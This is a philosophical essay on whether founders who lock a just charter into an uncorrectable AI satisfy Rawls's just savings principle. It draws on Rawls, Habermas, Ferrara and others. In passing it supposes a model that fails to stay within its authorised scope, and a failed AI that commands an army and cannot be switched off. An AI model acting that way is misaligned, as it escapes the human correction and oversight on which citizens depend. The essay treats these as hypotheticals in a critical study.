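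Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They also point out that some kinds of stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run, which is what the founders have in mind.

But the founders can't simply apply the figure of millions of years to their own case, because it depends on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. A single society with a charter has no such agreement, and a foreign army could defeat its AI.

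Some of the methods would also violate the charter. Forethought's article notes that a very cautious institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would halt progress in philosophy and perhaps social progress in general. An AI that forbade its citizens such reasoning to protect their freedom of thought would destroy that freedom. Heavy surveillance has the same problem. A tyrant's AI could use all of these methods, but the founders' AI would have to do without some of them, so just institutions may be harder to lock in than unjust ones.

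In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Will MacAskill of Forethought considers what would happen if AI squeezed a century of technological progress into ten years. Human decision-making would not speed up to match. If the last hundred years had gone by ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day instead of thirteen. MacAskill recalls Robert Kennedy's remark that, with only 24 hours to decide, American leaders would probably have acted far more aggressively. An AI might cope with events at that speed better than courts and parliaments, which gives the founders a reason to act. But they also have a reason to worry. MacAskill expects governments to adopt AI more slowly than companies, partly because people will question the legitimacy of giving it political power.

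In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AI with human-level general abilities concentrates the world economy in few hands and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. If that danger is real, the founders want to protect their institutions with a technology that is also one of the main threats to them.

The founders would also need developers who can install an objective reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI systems than about predicting and controlling other people. They said the problem was still unsolved, but suspected that enough time and effort would solve it. Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. The model would be unfit to run the charter, because staying within scope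 is much simpler than applying the difference principle to an economy nobody has seen yet. The developer could still withhold the model, but the founders give up that power when they switch their system on.

How reliable would the AI have to be? The earlier figure of 5% left out the possibility of recovery. Let $p$ be the chance that a generation loses just institutions and $r$ the chance that a generation without them restores them. In the long run losses and recoveries balance, so the share $J$ of generations that live under just institutions satisfies

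$$pJ = r(1 - J), \quad \text{which gives} \quad J = \frac{r}{p + r}$$

With $p$ at 5% and $r$ at 20%, the share is 80%. Suppose the AI either fails permanently at the start, with probability $f$, or works forever. Its expected share is then $1 - f$, which is higher than 80% whenever $f$ is below 20%. On these invented figures, the founders could accept a one in six chance of permanent disaster and still expect a higher share with the AI.

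Rawls would probably not let them rely on an average here. As Picchio explains, Rawls thinks it is rational to choose the option with the best worst outcome when people can't estimate the probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept what the alternative might lead to. Rawls suggests that the last condition may be enough by itself. A failed AI that commands an army and nobody can switch off surely meets it.

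The founders reply that human government can also end in tyranny, and that someone who spends her whole life under a tyrant gains nothing if the tyranny ends after her death. A self-interested chooser may therefore see the worst outcomes of human government and of a locked-in AI as equally bad. The AI would be worse, though, if it were harder to resist or escape than a human dictator, which seems likely because a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to shoot.

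### Would the lock come too early?

Even if developers solve all this and the AI works, the argument that the founders may install it now assumes that their society has reached the steady-state stage, in which people need only maintain their institutions. Rawls made the test for reaching that stage stricter. In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, net saving ends once just institutions are firmly established. The revised edition adds, as Picchio notes, that people must effectively have all the basic liberties, and it would be hard to name a country that clearly passes the revised test.

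The founders' institutions are only roughly just. If that means their society is still in the accumulation stage, their duty is to further just arrangements that don't exist yet. An AI that preserves the present arrangements would also preserve their faults, as if the generation with a stock of 88 had decided that no later generation's stock should reach 100.

Rawls seems to excuse founders whose objective is not fully just, but that excuse can lapse as circumstances change. He says that people must do their part in institutions that are just, or "as just as it is reasonable to expect in the circumstances" (p. 99). A poor country that pays for defence lawyers only in murder trials may be doing all that can reasonably be expected. After fifty years of growth it could pay for them in every criminal trial, and if the AI still enforces the old rule, poor defendants will go without lawyers for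 no good reason.

How much this objection matters depends on what a society in the accumulation stage still lacks. Paden, in *Rawls's Just Savings Principle and the Sense of Justice*, holds that the treatment of future generations should be governed by nonideal theory, the part of Rawls's theory that deals with people and institutions that fall short of justice. Paden regards future people as outsiders whom the present generation should enable to become members of a just society. This suggests that a society still has to become just while it is saving, so locking in an objective then would be too early.

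Picchio doubts that the whole accumulation stage is a transition to justice, because the difference principle would then not apply until the stage ended. He thinks the problem of saving arises for a society that is already just. On his reading, a society's institutions can be just but not yet secure. The founders could say that theirs lack only security, but they would have to show that "roughly just" institutions are sufficiently just.

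The founders could avoid the whole dispute by directing the AI to establish and preserve whatever institutions satisfy Rawls's two principles, rather than to keep the present courts and taxes. Such an AI would raise the stock from 88 to 100 and pay for more defence lawyers as soon as the country could afford them. The founders would be fixing only the goal, which fits Rawls's remark that the end of saving comes first and that circumstances settle the details later.

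This reply works only if the two principles are correct and the AI can work out what they require in conditions its builders never imagined. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, says in the interview that he has "no clue" what a good society would look like if it contained trillions of AI beings as well as humans. The founders would be asking the AI to find the answer and then impose it on everyone.

The new objective would also be harder to install. Auditors can check whether a system keeps to a fixed list of courts and tax rates by comparing the list with what the system does. If the objective is to do whatever justice requires, they can't check it without first agreeing on what justice requires. So the founders have to choose between a narrow objective that they can verify but that preserves present faults, and a broad one that might correct those faults but would largely have to be taken on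 trust.

Finally, the reply assumes that an AI can further justice on people's behalf. During the accumulation stage somebody has to go without, and Rawls says that the poor normally do their share by "accepting as a political judgment" the policies that will benefit later generations (p. 258). An AI could impose the same policies without the poor accepting them, and the stock would still reach 100 on the same date. But if acceptance is part of what Rawls means by saving, the poor would not have saved, even though they had gone without.

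## Is successors' ability to judge and reform part of what must be saved?

If saving requires the savers to accept what they give up, it might also require something of the people who inherit. Rawls comes closest to saying so in a parenthesis on page 256 of *A Theory of Justice*, where he explains that the "fair equivalent in real capital" each generation passes on includes not only factories and machines but also the knowledge, culture, techniques and skills that "make possible just institutions and the fair value of liberty". The founders' AI keeps the institutions running whether or not anybody understands them, so if the woman born eighty years later never learns how they work, she may not have inherited all the capital she was due.

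### One parenthesis, two readings

On the instrumental reading, skills count as capital because institutions need them. Courts need people who can weigh evidence, so a generation that trained no judges would leave its successors too little. If a machine can weigh evidence better, courts no longer need people with that skill, and the duty to pass it on ends. Once printing had spread, nobody owed their grandchildren the skill of copying books by hand. The Seven Pillars Institute seems to read Rawls this way. It says the critical feature of this capital is that it helps maintain just institutions, and it excludes natural resources that don't.

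On the constitutive reading, some of the skills are part of what people save for. Political liberty has its fair value only if citizens can use it, and using it consists partly in understanding a proposal, judging it and arguing about it. An AI could do all this for a citizen, but then she would not have done it herself. Similarly, someone becomes able to play the piano through years of practice, and a recording doesn't give her that ability, even if it sounds better than her own playing would.

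Some of Rawls's words fit the instrumental reading better. People usually hold capital for what it yields, and they accept something different as an "equivalent" if it is worth as much. "Make possible" also fits, because a skill that institutions can do without no longer makes them possible, so it arguably stops being capital in Rawls's sense.

But Rawls wants the skills to make possible the fair value of liberty as well as just institutions. He repeats the pair on page 263, where each age must do its share towards the conditions for "just institutions and the fair value of liberty". He would hardly have needed to add fair value if he cared only about well-run institutions. He also writes on page 252 that a generation must "preserve the gains of culture and civilization" as well as keep its just institutions intact, which suggests that good institutions don't make up for a lost culture. Someone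 who favours the instrumental reading can reply that fair value is one feature of just institutions, and that Rawls mentions it for emphasis.

### Can machinery stand in for citizens?

Economists have a similar disagreement about nature. Weak sustainability allows a generation to run down one kind of capital as long as the total does not fall, so it may cut down a forest if it leaves factories of equal value. Strong sustainability requires it to maintain certain kinds of capital however much it leaves of the others, because a factory can't do everything a forest does.

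The same two tests apply to the founders' bequest. Suppose that just institutions need 100 units of support, and that today 20 come from the machinery of state, such as court buildings, records and computers, and 80 from civic competence. The AI then adds so much machinery that competence can shrink to 10 units without total support falling below 100.

| | Machinery of state | Civic competence | Total |
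|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| The AI bequest | 95 | 10 | 105 |
| The AI bequest plus schooling | 95 | 50 | 145 |

If $M$ is the support from machinery and $C$ the support from competence, the weak test is

$$M + C \ge 100$$

and the strong test adds a floor under competence, here set at 50:

$$M + C \ge 100 \quad \text{and} \quad C \ge 50$$

The AI bequest passes the weak test by 5 units but fails the strong test by 40. It would still fail the strong test if the founders raised the machinery to 1,000. Only more competence would help, as in the last row.

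The instrumental reading leads naturally to the weak test and the constitutive reading to the strong one, but a cautious instrumentalist might also want a floor as insurance. If the AI broke down and the machinery supplied only 20 again, the institutions would have 30 of the 100 units they need. The instrumentalist's floor can be lower the more reliable the AI is, and it is zero for a perfectly reliable AI. On the constitutive reading, the floor stays at 50 however reliable the AI is.

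The strong test requires only 50 units of competence, though people supply 80 today, because some loss is probably harmless. Rawls writes on page 200 that only a small fraction of people in a well-governed state may give much of their time to politics, and that there are many other forms of human good. But he adds that this fraction should come more or less equally from all parts of society. If a few thousand constitutional lawyers held all 50 units, the bequest would pass the strong test as written, but everyone else would still have to take the lawyers' word for what the AI was doing. A proper test would also have to measure how widely people share the competence.

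Rawls returned to savings in *The Law of Peoples*, his 1999 book on international justice, where his wording is closer to the weak test. Once institutions are just, people need only see that the existing stock is "maintained, or replaced", and he measures saving partly by "aggregate capital accumulated" (p. 107). But "replaced" may only mean replacing something with another of the same kind, such as an old roof with a new one. In the same sentence he wants people to use nonrenewable resources carefully, so he did not think everything could be swapped for something else. He doesn't say whether people could replace civic competence once it was lost.

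### What makes a political liberty worth having

The answer therefore depends largely on what the fair value of liberty is. Rawls distinguishes a liberty from its worth (p. 179). Two women may have the same right to vote, but the right is worth more to the one who can do more with it. On his account, poverty and ignorance reduce the worth of a person's liberty but not the liberty itself. He accepts that the worth of most liberties will vary with wealth and authority, but for the political liberties he requires that everyone have a fair opportunity to take part and to influence the result.

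He explains this fair value partly by comparison. People with similar talents and motivation should have roughly the same chance of holding political authority, whatever their class (p. 197). A defender of the fulfilment view could therefore argue that if the AI leaves everybody equally ignorant about courts and taxes, nobody has an advantage, and liberty seems to keep its fair value.

The defence probably fails, because Rawls also sets a standard that doesn't depend on how citizens compare with one another. He says all citizens should have the means to inform themselves about political issues, be in a position to assess how proposals affect them, and have a fair chance to put forward alternatives (p. 198). Equally ignorant citizens would not meet this standard. An AI adviser could give the woman the information and tell her which proposal would suit her best, but if she can only repeat its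 verdict, she isn't in a position to assess how the proposals affect her.

Rawls also says that the grounds for self-government "are not solely instrumental" (p. 205). Following John Stuart Mill, he argues that a citizen who is expected to vote will form opinions. To defend them she must appeal to principles that others can accept, and this develops her intellect and moral sense. He makes a related point about education, whose economic value he considers no more important, and perhaps less, than its role in enabling a person to enjoy her society's culture and take part in its affairs (p. 87). An AI that made human judges and tax officials redundant would remove the economic reason for training them, but not the cultural and civic one.

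A sceptic could point out that most of these benefits come from self-government's effects on citizens' characters rather than on legislation, so the woman might not need real politics if debating clubs had the same effects. But Rawls also says that political liberty gives each person "an equal voice along with others" in settling basic social conditions, which debating clubs don't provide.

Rawls explains fair value most clearly in the preface to the revised edition, dated 1990. By then he based the basic liberties on the two moral powers, a sense of justice and the capacity for a view of one's own good, an account he developed in *Political Liberalism*. The equal political liberties and their fair value are meant to ensure that people can exercise these powers in a way that is "free, informed, and effective" (p. xiii). In the first of the two cases he had in mind, citizens use their sense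 of justice to apply the principles of justice to society's main institutions, work that the founders have mostly given to the AI.

This is the best textual evidence for the constitutive reading. If the point of fair value is that citizens themselves make informed judgements about their institutions, nobody can supply it by making those judgements for them. But the evidence isn't conclusive. The parenthesis about capital dates from 1971, and the preface, written nearly twenty years later, can't prove what Rawls meant by it. Choosers who want to exercise their moral powers also want to be safe from tyranny, and they might give up some of that exercise for a great deal of safety if the AI really provided it.

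In the same preface, Rawls regrets not having distinguished more sharply between a welfare state and a property-owning democracy. A welfare state lets no one fall below a decent standard of life and redistributes income afterwards to those who need it. A property-owning democracy spreads productive assets and "educated abilities and trained skills" widely from the start, so that all citizens can "manage their own affairs" (p. xv). The woman born eighty years later has fair trials and enough money to live on, so her society looks like an unusually well-run welfare state. The AI could give her shares in the country's factories at birth, but it would have to train her before she could have trained skills.

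### Would a good captain be enough?

Rawls does not always put self-government so high, and the fulfilment view has three passages of its own.

In the first, on page 202, Rawls considers someone who has to choose between the political liberties and all the others. She would do far better under a good sovereign who respected freedom of conscience and of the person and upheld the rule of law. The founders' AI might be such a sovereign. But Rawls presents this ranking of the liberties as a tenet of classical liberalism, and he says only that his theory allows, but does not require, people to treat the political liberties as less essential.

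The second is a comparison with a ship, whose passengers let the captain steer because they believe he knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do (p. 205). Rawls uses it to explain Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, and says he discusses the proposal only as an illustration. Even in the comparison, the passengers have decided to trust the captain, whereas the woman was born after the objective was locked in and can't change it.

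The third passage is harder to dismiss, because Rawls is speaking for himself and his subject is saving. He writes that the electorate should have the final say on how much to save "only because it is more likely to be correct" than a government with the power to overrule it (p. 261). If an AI were more likely to be correct than either, the same reason would support letting the AI decide.

But Rawls allows that when the electorate is badly wrong, a believer in democracy may resort to civil disobedience or conscientious refusal on behalf of later generations. This safeguard works only if some citizens can recognise an injustice that most others have missed. Even where Rawls values voting for its results, he relies on citizens' ability to judge and correct those results.

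### People who save out of a sense of justice

Paden argues that none of Rawls's own arguments for the savings principle succeeds. He says Rawls hints at a better one, which bases the duty of saving on a sense of justice that people in the original position would have.

Paden holds that savers should bring outsiders into a just society, and whether the founders do this depends on what membership involves. The woman born eighty years later lives in their society and obeys its laws, but a tourist does the same. If members are people who use their sense of justice to uphold their institutions and to judge them, the founders have only partly let her in. It is also odd for founders to act on their own sense of justice and leave their successors so little to do with theirs. But Paden's argument is about why people should save. A defender of the reform view would need a further argument to show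 that savers must also pass on the same motive and the means to act on it.

The founders could also draw support from Paden (1997), who argues in *Reconstructing Rawls's Law of Peoples* that all societies seek one good, the protection of their just institutions. If that is a society's only interest, the AI serves it very well.

A defender of the reform view might instead cite page 257, where Rawls writes that generations "are not subordinate to one another any more than individuals are". He was defending the early savers, but earlier generations can also subordinate later ones. If one adult took permanent control of another's affairs, however kindly, most people would say that he had subordinated her.

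The founders have a fair answer, because justice would bind the woman even without an AI. Rawls goes on to say that the same conception of justice should govern relations between generations and between contemporaries, and stopping a man from robbing his neighbour does not subordinate him. But the founders hold her to their own interpretation of justice as well as to justice itself. If she thinks that the difference principle lets a society choose more leisure and less income, and the AI applies the opposite reading, she must always give way. Among contemporaries, that would look like subordination. Still, the passage is only modest support, because Rawls was writing about whose aims count, not about who has final authority to interpret his principles.

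### What one people owes another

*The Law of Peoples* gives more support to the reform view. In sections 15 and 16, Rawls argues that well-ordered peoples have a duty to assist "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions, the skills and often the resources they need to become well-ordered. Rawls calls a people well-ordered if it is liberal or at least "decent", which means that it honours human rights and gives every group some voice in government. He compares the duty of assistance with just savings, and writes that the two "express the same underlying idea" (p. 107). Both duties end when people have just or decent institutions.

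Rawls says assistance should enable a burdened society "to manage their own affairs reasonably and rationally" (p. 111). Those who give it must not act paternalistically, because its final aim is the freedom and equality of the people they are helping. Suppose a rich country sent a poor one an AI that ran its courts and taxes perfectly and that nobody could remove. The poor country would have good institutions, but its people would not be managing their own affairs, so the rich country would not have achieved Rawls's aim. If saving and assistance share one underlying idea, the founders who lock in a just AI objective have failed in the same way.

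Rawls also doubts that anyone can deliver just institutions from outside. He thinks a society's political culture matters far more than its resources. His examples are Japan, which did well with few resources, and Argentina, which had many and still ran into serious difficulties. He considers sending money often essential but never enough. In terms of the earlier figures, he thinks most of the 100 units have to come from citizens. But he was generalising from a world without advanced AI, and the founders claim to have changed that.

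Defenders of the fulfilment view can reply that the comparison may not carry over from peoples to generations. Rawls held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, that the right principle for regulating a thing depends on what kind of thing it is. Two peoples exist side by side, each with its own government, and a rule against paternalism protects one from the other. Generations don't begin as independent equals, because each one raises the next, and parents who refused to decide anything for their children would be bad parents.

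*Rawls' Duty of Assistance*, a defence of that duty, gives the founders more support. It favours a proposal by the political theorist Laura Valentini that principles of assistance presuppose a system of just entitlements. Just savings, by contrast, helps to determine what each generation is entitled to, so the two duties may work differently. The article also points out that a people with a duty to help every society become well-ordered may have to change, or vigorously shape, the institutions of other countries. The founders could say they have done no more than vigorously shape their successors' institutions. But their AI stays in place, while assistance is meant to end with the helpers leaving.

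In any case, the reply doesn't address a sentence on page 118, where Rawls writes that real saving and assistance both "assure the essentials of political autonomy". For saving, he means the autonomy of "free and equal citizens". This states directly what saving is for, so it doesn't depend on the comparison with foreign aid.

The founders must therefore argue that the woman has the essentials of political autonomy because she can vote on whatever the charter leaves open. Rawls never says how much counts as essential, so this argument can't be refuted outright. But Neufeld (2022), who develops Rawls's political liberalism, treats full political autonomy as partly something citizens share. If that is right, the founders can't provide it just by leaving each citizen free to run her own life.

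Another passage makes their position harder to defend. Rawls describes a "benevolent absolutism", a regime that honours human rights but is not well-ordered, because it doesn't give its members "a meaningful role in making political decisions" (p. 92). He also says that the aim of saving is just institutions for a constitutional democracy or some other well-ordered society (p. 107). So people aren't supposed to save for a benevolent absolutism, however well it treats them. Citizens under the founders' AI do vote, which counts against calling their regime a benevolent absolutism. But the AI also sets the taxes and settles conflicts between liberties, and the more it decides in this way, the less meaningful citizens' political role becomes.

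### An AI that teaches

Defenders of the fulfilment view can reply more simply by accepting the constitutive reading and arguing that the founders could satisfy it by instructing the AI to educate citizens. In the table, schooling raises civic competence from 10 to 50 while the machinery stays at 95, and the bequest then passes both tests. A society that no longer needs many human officials could presumably afford the teachers, and the AI might be an excellent teacher itself. Whether people would keep up skills they rarely use in earnest is a separate empirical question that Rawls's text can't settle.

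This reply is good enough to refute anyone who thinks that an AI must leave people ignorant. It has two weaknesses.

The first is that the AI would be teaching people to judge the AI. Taylor argues in *Rawls's Conception of Autonomy* that Rawls took seriously the threat that institutions pose to self-government by shaping people, an idea that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. An AI teacher could pose this threat without lying. If it taught constitutional history accurately but picked examples in which reform ended in disaster, its pupils would grow up wary of reform. Rawls says that people who choose principles for others must, if possible, make choices that will seem reasonable to those others once they come of age (p. 183). The founders could claim to have passed this test if the woman approves of the charter at thirty, but her approval means little if the AI taught her what to approve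 of.

Ordinary schools raise the same worry, since democracies also teach children to admire their constitutions. But human teachers disagree with one another, and adults who come to think their schools misled them can vote to change the schools. The founders might reproduce some of this by leaving education to people, or by having several independent systems teach rival views. They would then have to let people control something that could turn the next generation against the charter.

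The second weakness is that schooling gives people civic competence but not the power to make reforms, and Rawls wanted people's exercise of their moral powers to be effective as well as informed.

An educated woman would probably mind this more than an uneducated one. In a note to *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls quotes Mill's claim that the desire for liberty grows stronger "as intelligence and the moral faculties are more developed". If Mill is right, the better the AI teaches, the more its pupils will want the power of reform that the founders withheld from them.

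### How far Rawls's text settles the matter

A parenthetical remark is unlikely to settle much. Picchio observes that Rawls discussed justice between generations only briefly and in passing, and that these discussions dealt with economic matters. A chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* (2021) says that the savings principle needs more detail than Rawls gave it before anyone can weigh it against utilitarian theories of growth.

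Another difficulty is that Rawls never had to choose between the two readings. In the cases he discusses, competent citizens are both the best means to just institutions and part of what he values in them. A typical example is his discussion of how to relieve population pressure. In the late 1970s the Indian state of Kerala enabled women to vote, get an education and own property. Between 1979 and 1991 its birth rate fell from 3.0 to 1.8, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0 under harsh restrictions on family size. Rawls calls Kerala's policy both the most effective and the most acceptable (p. 110). He doesn't say what he would have thought if the coercive policy had worked better. The founders' AI separates the effectiveness of competent citizens from their value, because for the first time the best means to just institutions might not involve them.

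On civic competence, the parenthesis alone could be read either way, but the later passages on fair value, the moral powers and political autonomy still support the reform view. Founders who left machinery worth 95 and competence worth 10 would very likely have saved too little by Rawls's standards, even if their courts never convicted an innocent person. Defenders of the fulfilment view can accommodate this by adding schools to the bequest.

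The text offers less support for counting the power of reform as part of what must be saved. A right to amend a charter isn't knowledge, culture, a technique or a skill, so it isn't capital even in Rawls's broad sense. It can be included only as part of the fair value of liberty, on the ground that an ability to judge institutions is worth little to people who can't act on their judgement. That argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how much successors must be able to change, or that the two principles themselves must be open to revision.

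So a defender of the reform view can't argue only from what people must save. She also needs to show that institutions nobody can change are unjust. If she succeeds, the founders have failed in a more basic way, because they haven't passed on just institutions at all.

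## Can institutions be just if the people living under them cannot change them?

A defender of the reform view can try to show this from the founders' own premise, that their duty is to pass on just institutions. If she succeeds, the fulfilment view defeats itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. The duty of just savings requires a generation to pass on just institutions.
2. Institutions are just only if citizens have equal political liberty.
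3. Equal political liberty includes a share in changing the basic law.
4. The founders' AI takes that share away.
5. So the founders have not passed on just institutions, however well the courts and taxes work.

The fulfilment view starts from the first step, Rawls's first principle includes the second, and the fourth only describes what the founders built. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is less obvious than it looks, because people might have a full share in making ordinary laws without any share in rewriting the constitution.

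In section 36 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls comes close to asserting the third step. His principle of participation gives all citizens an equal right to take part in the constitutional process that makes the laws they must obey, and to determine its outcome. But "constitutional process" could mean either making a constitution or making ordinary laws under one. Rawls goes on to discuss elections and legislatures, which suggests that he mainly means ordinary lawmaking. The woman born eighty years later already takes part in that, at least on whatever the charter leaves open.

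He also thinks citizens can accept limits on their political liberty, such as a bill of rights or a two-thirds rule, if those limits make their other liberties sufficiently more secure. The founders could present their AI as the same trade-off on a larger scale. The trade-off gets harder to defend as the loss grows, though, and the woman has lost all say in changing the charter. A founder might answer that she still has equality, since nobody else alive can change it either. But that equality doesn't give her political liberty, just as censoring everyone equally wouldn't give people freedom of speech.

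Political liberty does not seem to require that people be able to change every part of their basic law. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abandon its protection of human dignity, and hardly anyone thinks this makes it unjust. Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, reports a survey of 735 past and present constitutions by the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who found that 28% contained clauses that no majority, however large, could change. Such clauses protect a system of government more often than they protect rights. More than a hundred constitutions protect a republic in this way, and some protect a monarchy. But Roznai found no constitution that was entirely unamendable, so the founders' charter would be the first.

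### Is the argument over before citizens arrive?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that Rawls's theory settles everything fundamental about justice before real citizens arrive, much as the founders do when they lock in an AI's objective. The theory has four stages. The choosers pick principles of justice, and then, as they learn more about their society, imagine framing a constitution, passing laws under it and applying those laws to particular cases. In *Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason* (1995), Habermas objected that real citizens find the results already built into their constitution and can't treat it as unfinished. He thought that when they argue about justice in public, they help keep the system stable but don't govern themselves as the people who founded it did.

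Rawls answered in "Reply to Habermas", published the same year, that the four stages are a way of thinking that citizens themselves can use, at any time, to judge and correct their constitution. They do not describe a historical founding or a plan that a philosopher hands to citizens. People work towards a just constitution over many generations. He held that citizens are fully autonomous in politics when they live under a reasonably just constitution, understand and endorse it, and revise it as social conditions change.

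Rawls's answer is a problem for the founders because it relies on the argument continuing after citizens arrive, and in their society it has ended. The woman can understand and endorse the charter but can't revise it, so she lacks full political autonomy as Rawls defines it. The founders might reply that Rawls asks citizens to revise a constitution only when conditions require it, and that their AI will adapt the charter's application to new conditions. But Rawls was describing adjustments that citizens make themselves.

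Rawls doesn't require people to have written their constitution in order to be autonomous under it, so the woman has no complaint merely because other people wrote hers. The founders can also point out that *The Law of Peoples* requires saving to assure only the "essentials" of political autonomy, which may be less than full autonomy. But they would then be conceding that they have left her with less autonomy than Rawls thought a citizen could have.

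Habermas developed his own view in *Constitutional Democracy* (2001), partly in answer to a puzzle from the legal theorist Frank Michelman. A founding assembly can't be fully democratic, because the rules that would make it democratic don't exist until it adopts them. An earlier assembly could have adopted those rules, but it would have faced the same problem, and so on without end. Habermas answered that a founding becomes democratic over time if later generations can continue the constitution as a project, recognising implications of its rights that earlier people missed, such as the claims of groups they had excluded.

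On this account, the founders need the woman's corrections, because only corrections by later people can make up for whatever was undemocratic about the founding. Their machine prevents those corrections. But Habermas expects each generation to judge the constitution by the same basic standards as its founders, so that it continues their project rather than starting an unrelated one. He would not support her if she wanted to abolish equal rights.

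### What even a large majority may not do

Rawls set a similar limit on constitutional change in *Political Liberalism*. He imagined Americans following the correct procedure to repeal the First Amendment, which protects religion, speech, the press and assembly, and to establish a state religion. He denied that following the procedure would make the change valid. In his view, the Supreme Court could declare it invalid, and if it went ahead anyway, it would be a constitutional breakdown or a revolution rather than an amendment.

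This passage strongly supports the fulfilment view. Rawls didn't think that citizens who repealed the First Amendment would only be using their political liberty, so on his view that liberty doesn't include a share in changing every part of the basic law. An AI that refused to certify the repeal would stop the woman from doing something that, for Rawls, she had no right to do. A Rawlsian must therefore reject the third step of the argument in its widest form.

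But his reasons for the limit support the reform view. Rawls thought amendments should adapt basic values to new circumstances, widen people's understanding of those values or fix weaknesses in how government works. The amendments that followed the American Civil War and the one that gave women the vote widened the country's understanding of equality, whereas repealing the First Amendment would reverse a basic value. The limit therefore rules out few changes, while the founders' AI rules out many more.

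| Change that the woman might want | Under Rawls's limit | Under the founders' AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal freedom of speech | Invalid | Impossible |
| Extend a basic liberty to people whom the charter left out | Valid | Impossible |
| Replace a presidential system with a parliamentary one | Valid | Impossible if the charter fixes the system |
| Choose more leisure and less income | A matter for ordinary politics | Impossible if the AI reads the difference principle the other way |

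In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls's "constitutional essentials" are the basic liberties, the general structure of government and a social minimum that covers basic needs. He does not include the difference principle. People can check fairly easily whether a country has free speech, but they will disagree about whether its taxes do as much as possible for the poorest, so he leaves that question mainly to legislatures. Founders who lock in both of his principles therefore entrench the difference principle, which Rawls would not have put in a constitution.

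Rawls says the First Amendment is entrenched because Americans have successfully lived by its ideas for two centuries, and he allows that the limit may not have applied at the start. A charter has no such history on the day the founders switch on their AI. After eighty years, people will have complied with it without being able to do otherwise, which is much weaker evidence that its ideas work for them.

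Rawls also does not give judges the final say over the constitution. He writes that it is in the end what the people, acting constitutionally through the other branches, allow the Supreme Court to say it is. He had in mind the 1930s, when a large and lasting majority supported President Roosevelt's New Deal and the Court stopped resisting economic regulation. The woman's generation might disagree just as strongly with the AI's reading of the charter, but it has no comparable way to make the AI change that reading.

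So a Rawlsian can defend a narrower version of the third step. Equal political liberty may not include a say in repealing the basic liberties, but it does seem to include a say in extending them, deciding what they mean and redesigning the government around them, all of which the founders have removed.

### Do the dead still belong to the people?

This conclusion depends on the living having some authority over a constitution they inherited, and Ferrara thinks Rawls's critics exaggerate that authority. *Sovereignty Across Generations* (2023) is his full defence of the sequential view, on which today's voters are only one part of the people who rule. In *Intergenerational Reciprocity and Sequential Democratic Sovereignty* (2025), he describes the book as supporting Rawls's view that the essentials of a constitution are implicitly unamendable. He calls the principle behind this "vertical reciprocity".

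Vertical reciprocity allows voters to amend the constitution only in ways that every generation of the people could accept, according to a summary by the philosopher Francesca Pasquali that Ferrara (2024) quotes with approval in *The Sequential Texture of Democracy*. In practice, these are amendments that preserve or expand individual autonomy. On this view, if 95% of voters wanted to abolish freedom of religion, a constitutional court should stop them, acting as a trustee for the whole people. Ferrara worries about populists, who treat the electorate's current wishes as the will of the people. He also fears that without a lasting constitution to share, citizens would fall back on ethnic nationalism as their only available identity.

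Pasquali objected that this leaves later generations less free than the founding one. Ferrara replies that a constitution creates the political freedom citizens exercise under it, much as the rules of chess create the game. Traffic rules restrict something people could do anyway, but a chess player can't complain that the rules limit his freedom to move a rook diagonally, because there is no game without them. On this view, the founders could tell the woman that their charter takes nothing from her, because without it she would have no vote.

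But players have changed the rules of chess. They gave the queen, once a weak piece, its present powers in the late fifteenth century. Anybody who dislikes the modern game can also stop playing or invent another, whereas the woman can't leave her institutions or create others. The comparison shows that political freedom needs some rules, but not that one generation may fix them for everybody else.

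The founders may also get less support from this theory than they expect. Ferrara wants courts to update a constitution without transforming it, and he praises how American judges have done this. In 1896 the Supreme Court held that racially separate facilities were compatible with the equal protection of the laws. In 1954 it held that segregated schools were not, and it later struck down bans on interracial and same-sex marriage. People had come to understand the same words differently. An AI could do the same only if it responded to changes in what citizens thought, but the founders built theirs to keep to the charter regardless.

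He also holds that a legal text has no definite meaning until somebody interprets it. Italy's constitution rejects war as a means of settling international disputes, but it doesn't specify whether "war" includes a civil war or a fight with a private militia. If he is right, the founders haven't fixed the meaning of their charter by fixing its words. The AI decides what the charter means in every hard case, and the woman is bound by interpretations the founders may never have considered.

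Ferrara also cares who made the constitution. He imagines an enlightened despot who enacts a just constitution with the citizens' consent, then uses AI and obliging historians to convince later generations that a body of citizens wrote it. Ferrara would not call the result a legitimate constitutional democracy, because the story of its founding is false. Michelman (2024), in *Political Liberalism, Dualist Democracy and the Call to Constituent Power*, asks why anyone should care who set up a regime that is now fully democratic and morally in order. That is a good question about an ordinary country, where citizens can remake whatever the despot left them. Citizens of the founders' society can't, so it matters a great deal whether their charter came from a national convention or a company's board.

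Even a national convention might not be enough. The later Rawls, as Ferrara reads him, thought that a constitution must rest on a conception of justice that fair choosers would accept and that is also the most reasonable one for the people who live under it. Otherwise all 195 countries ought ideally to have the same constitution. But a people changes over eighty years, and the charter reflects only what was most reasonable for the founders, which may not be most reasonable for the woman's generation.

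### What the living may be told to do

Gosseries denies that past members of a people have any authority over present ones. The simpler of his two reasons is that later decisions replace earlier ones. If a patient rewrites the instructions for her future medical care, doctors should follow the new version, provided she was competent when she wrote it. He calls this the logic of the "last word". It would apply even if nobody ever died, because a court isn't bound by what it said a year ago, although it should explain why it has changed its view.

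He puts more weight on the "living word". People should have power over a decision in proportion to how much it affects them, and he assumes that decisions made today can't affect the dead. It follows that the people now alive have more democratic authority over a constitution's meaning than all past generations combined, even though the dead outnumber them. Courts may still learn from their predecessors' arguments, but only because the arguments are good.

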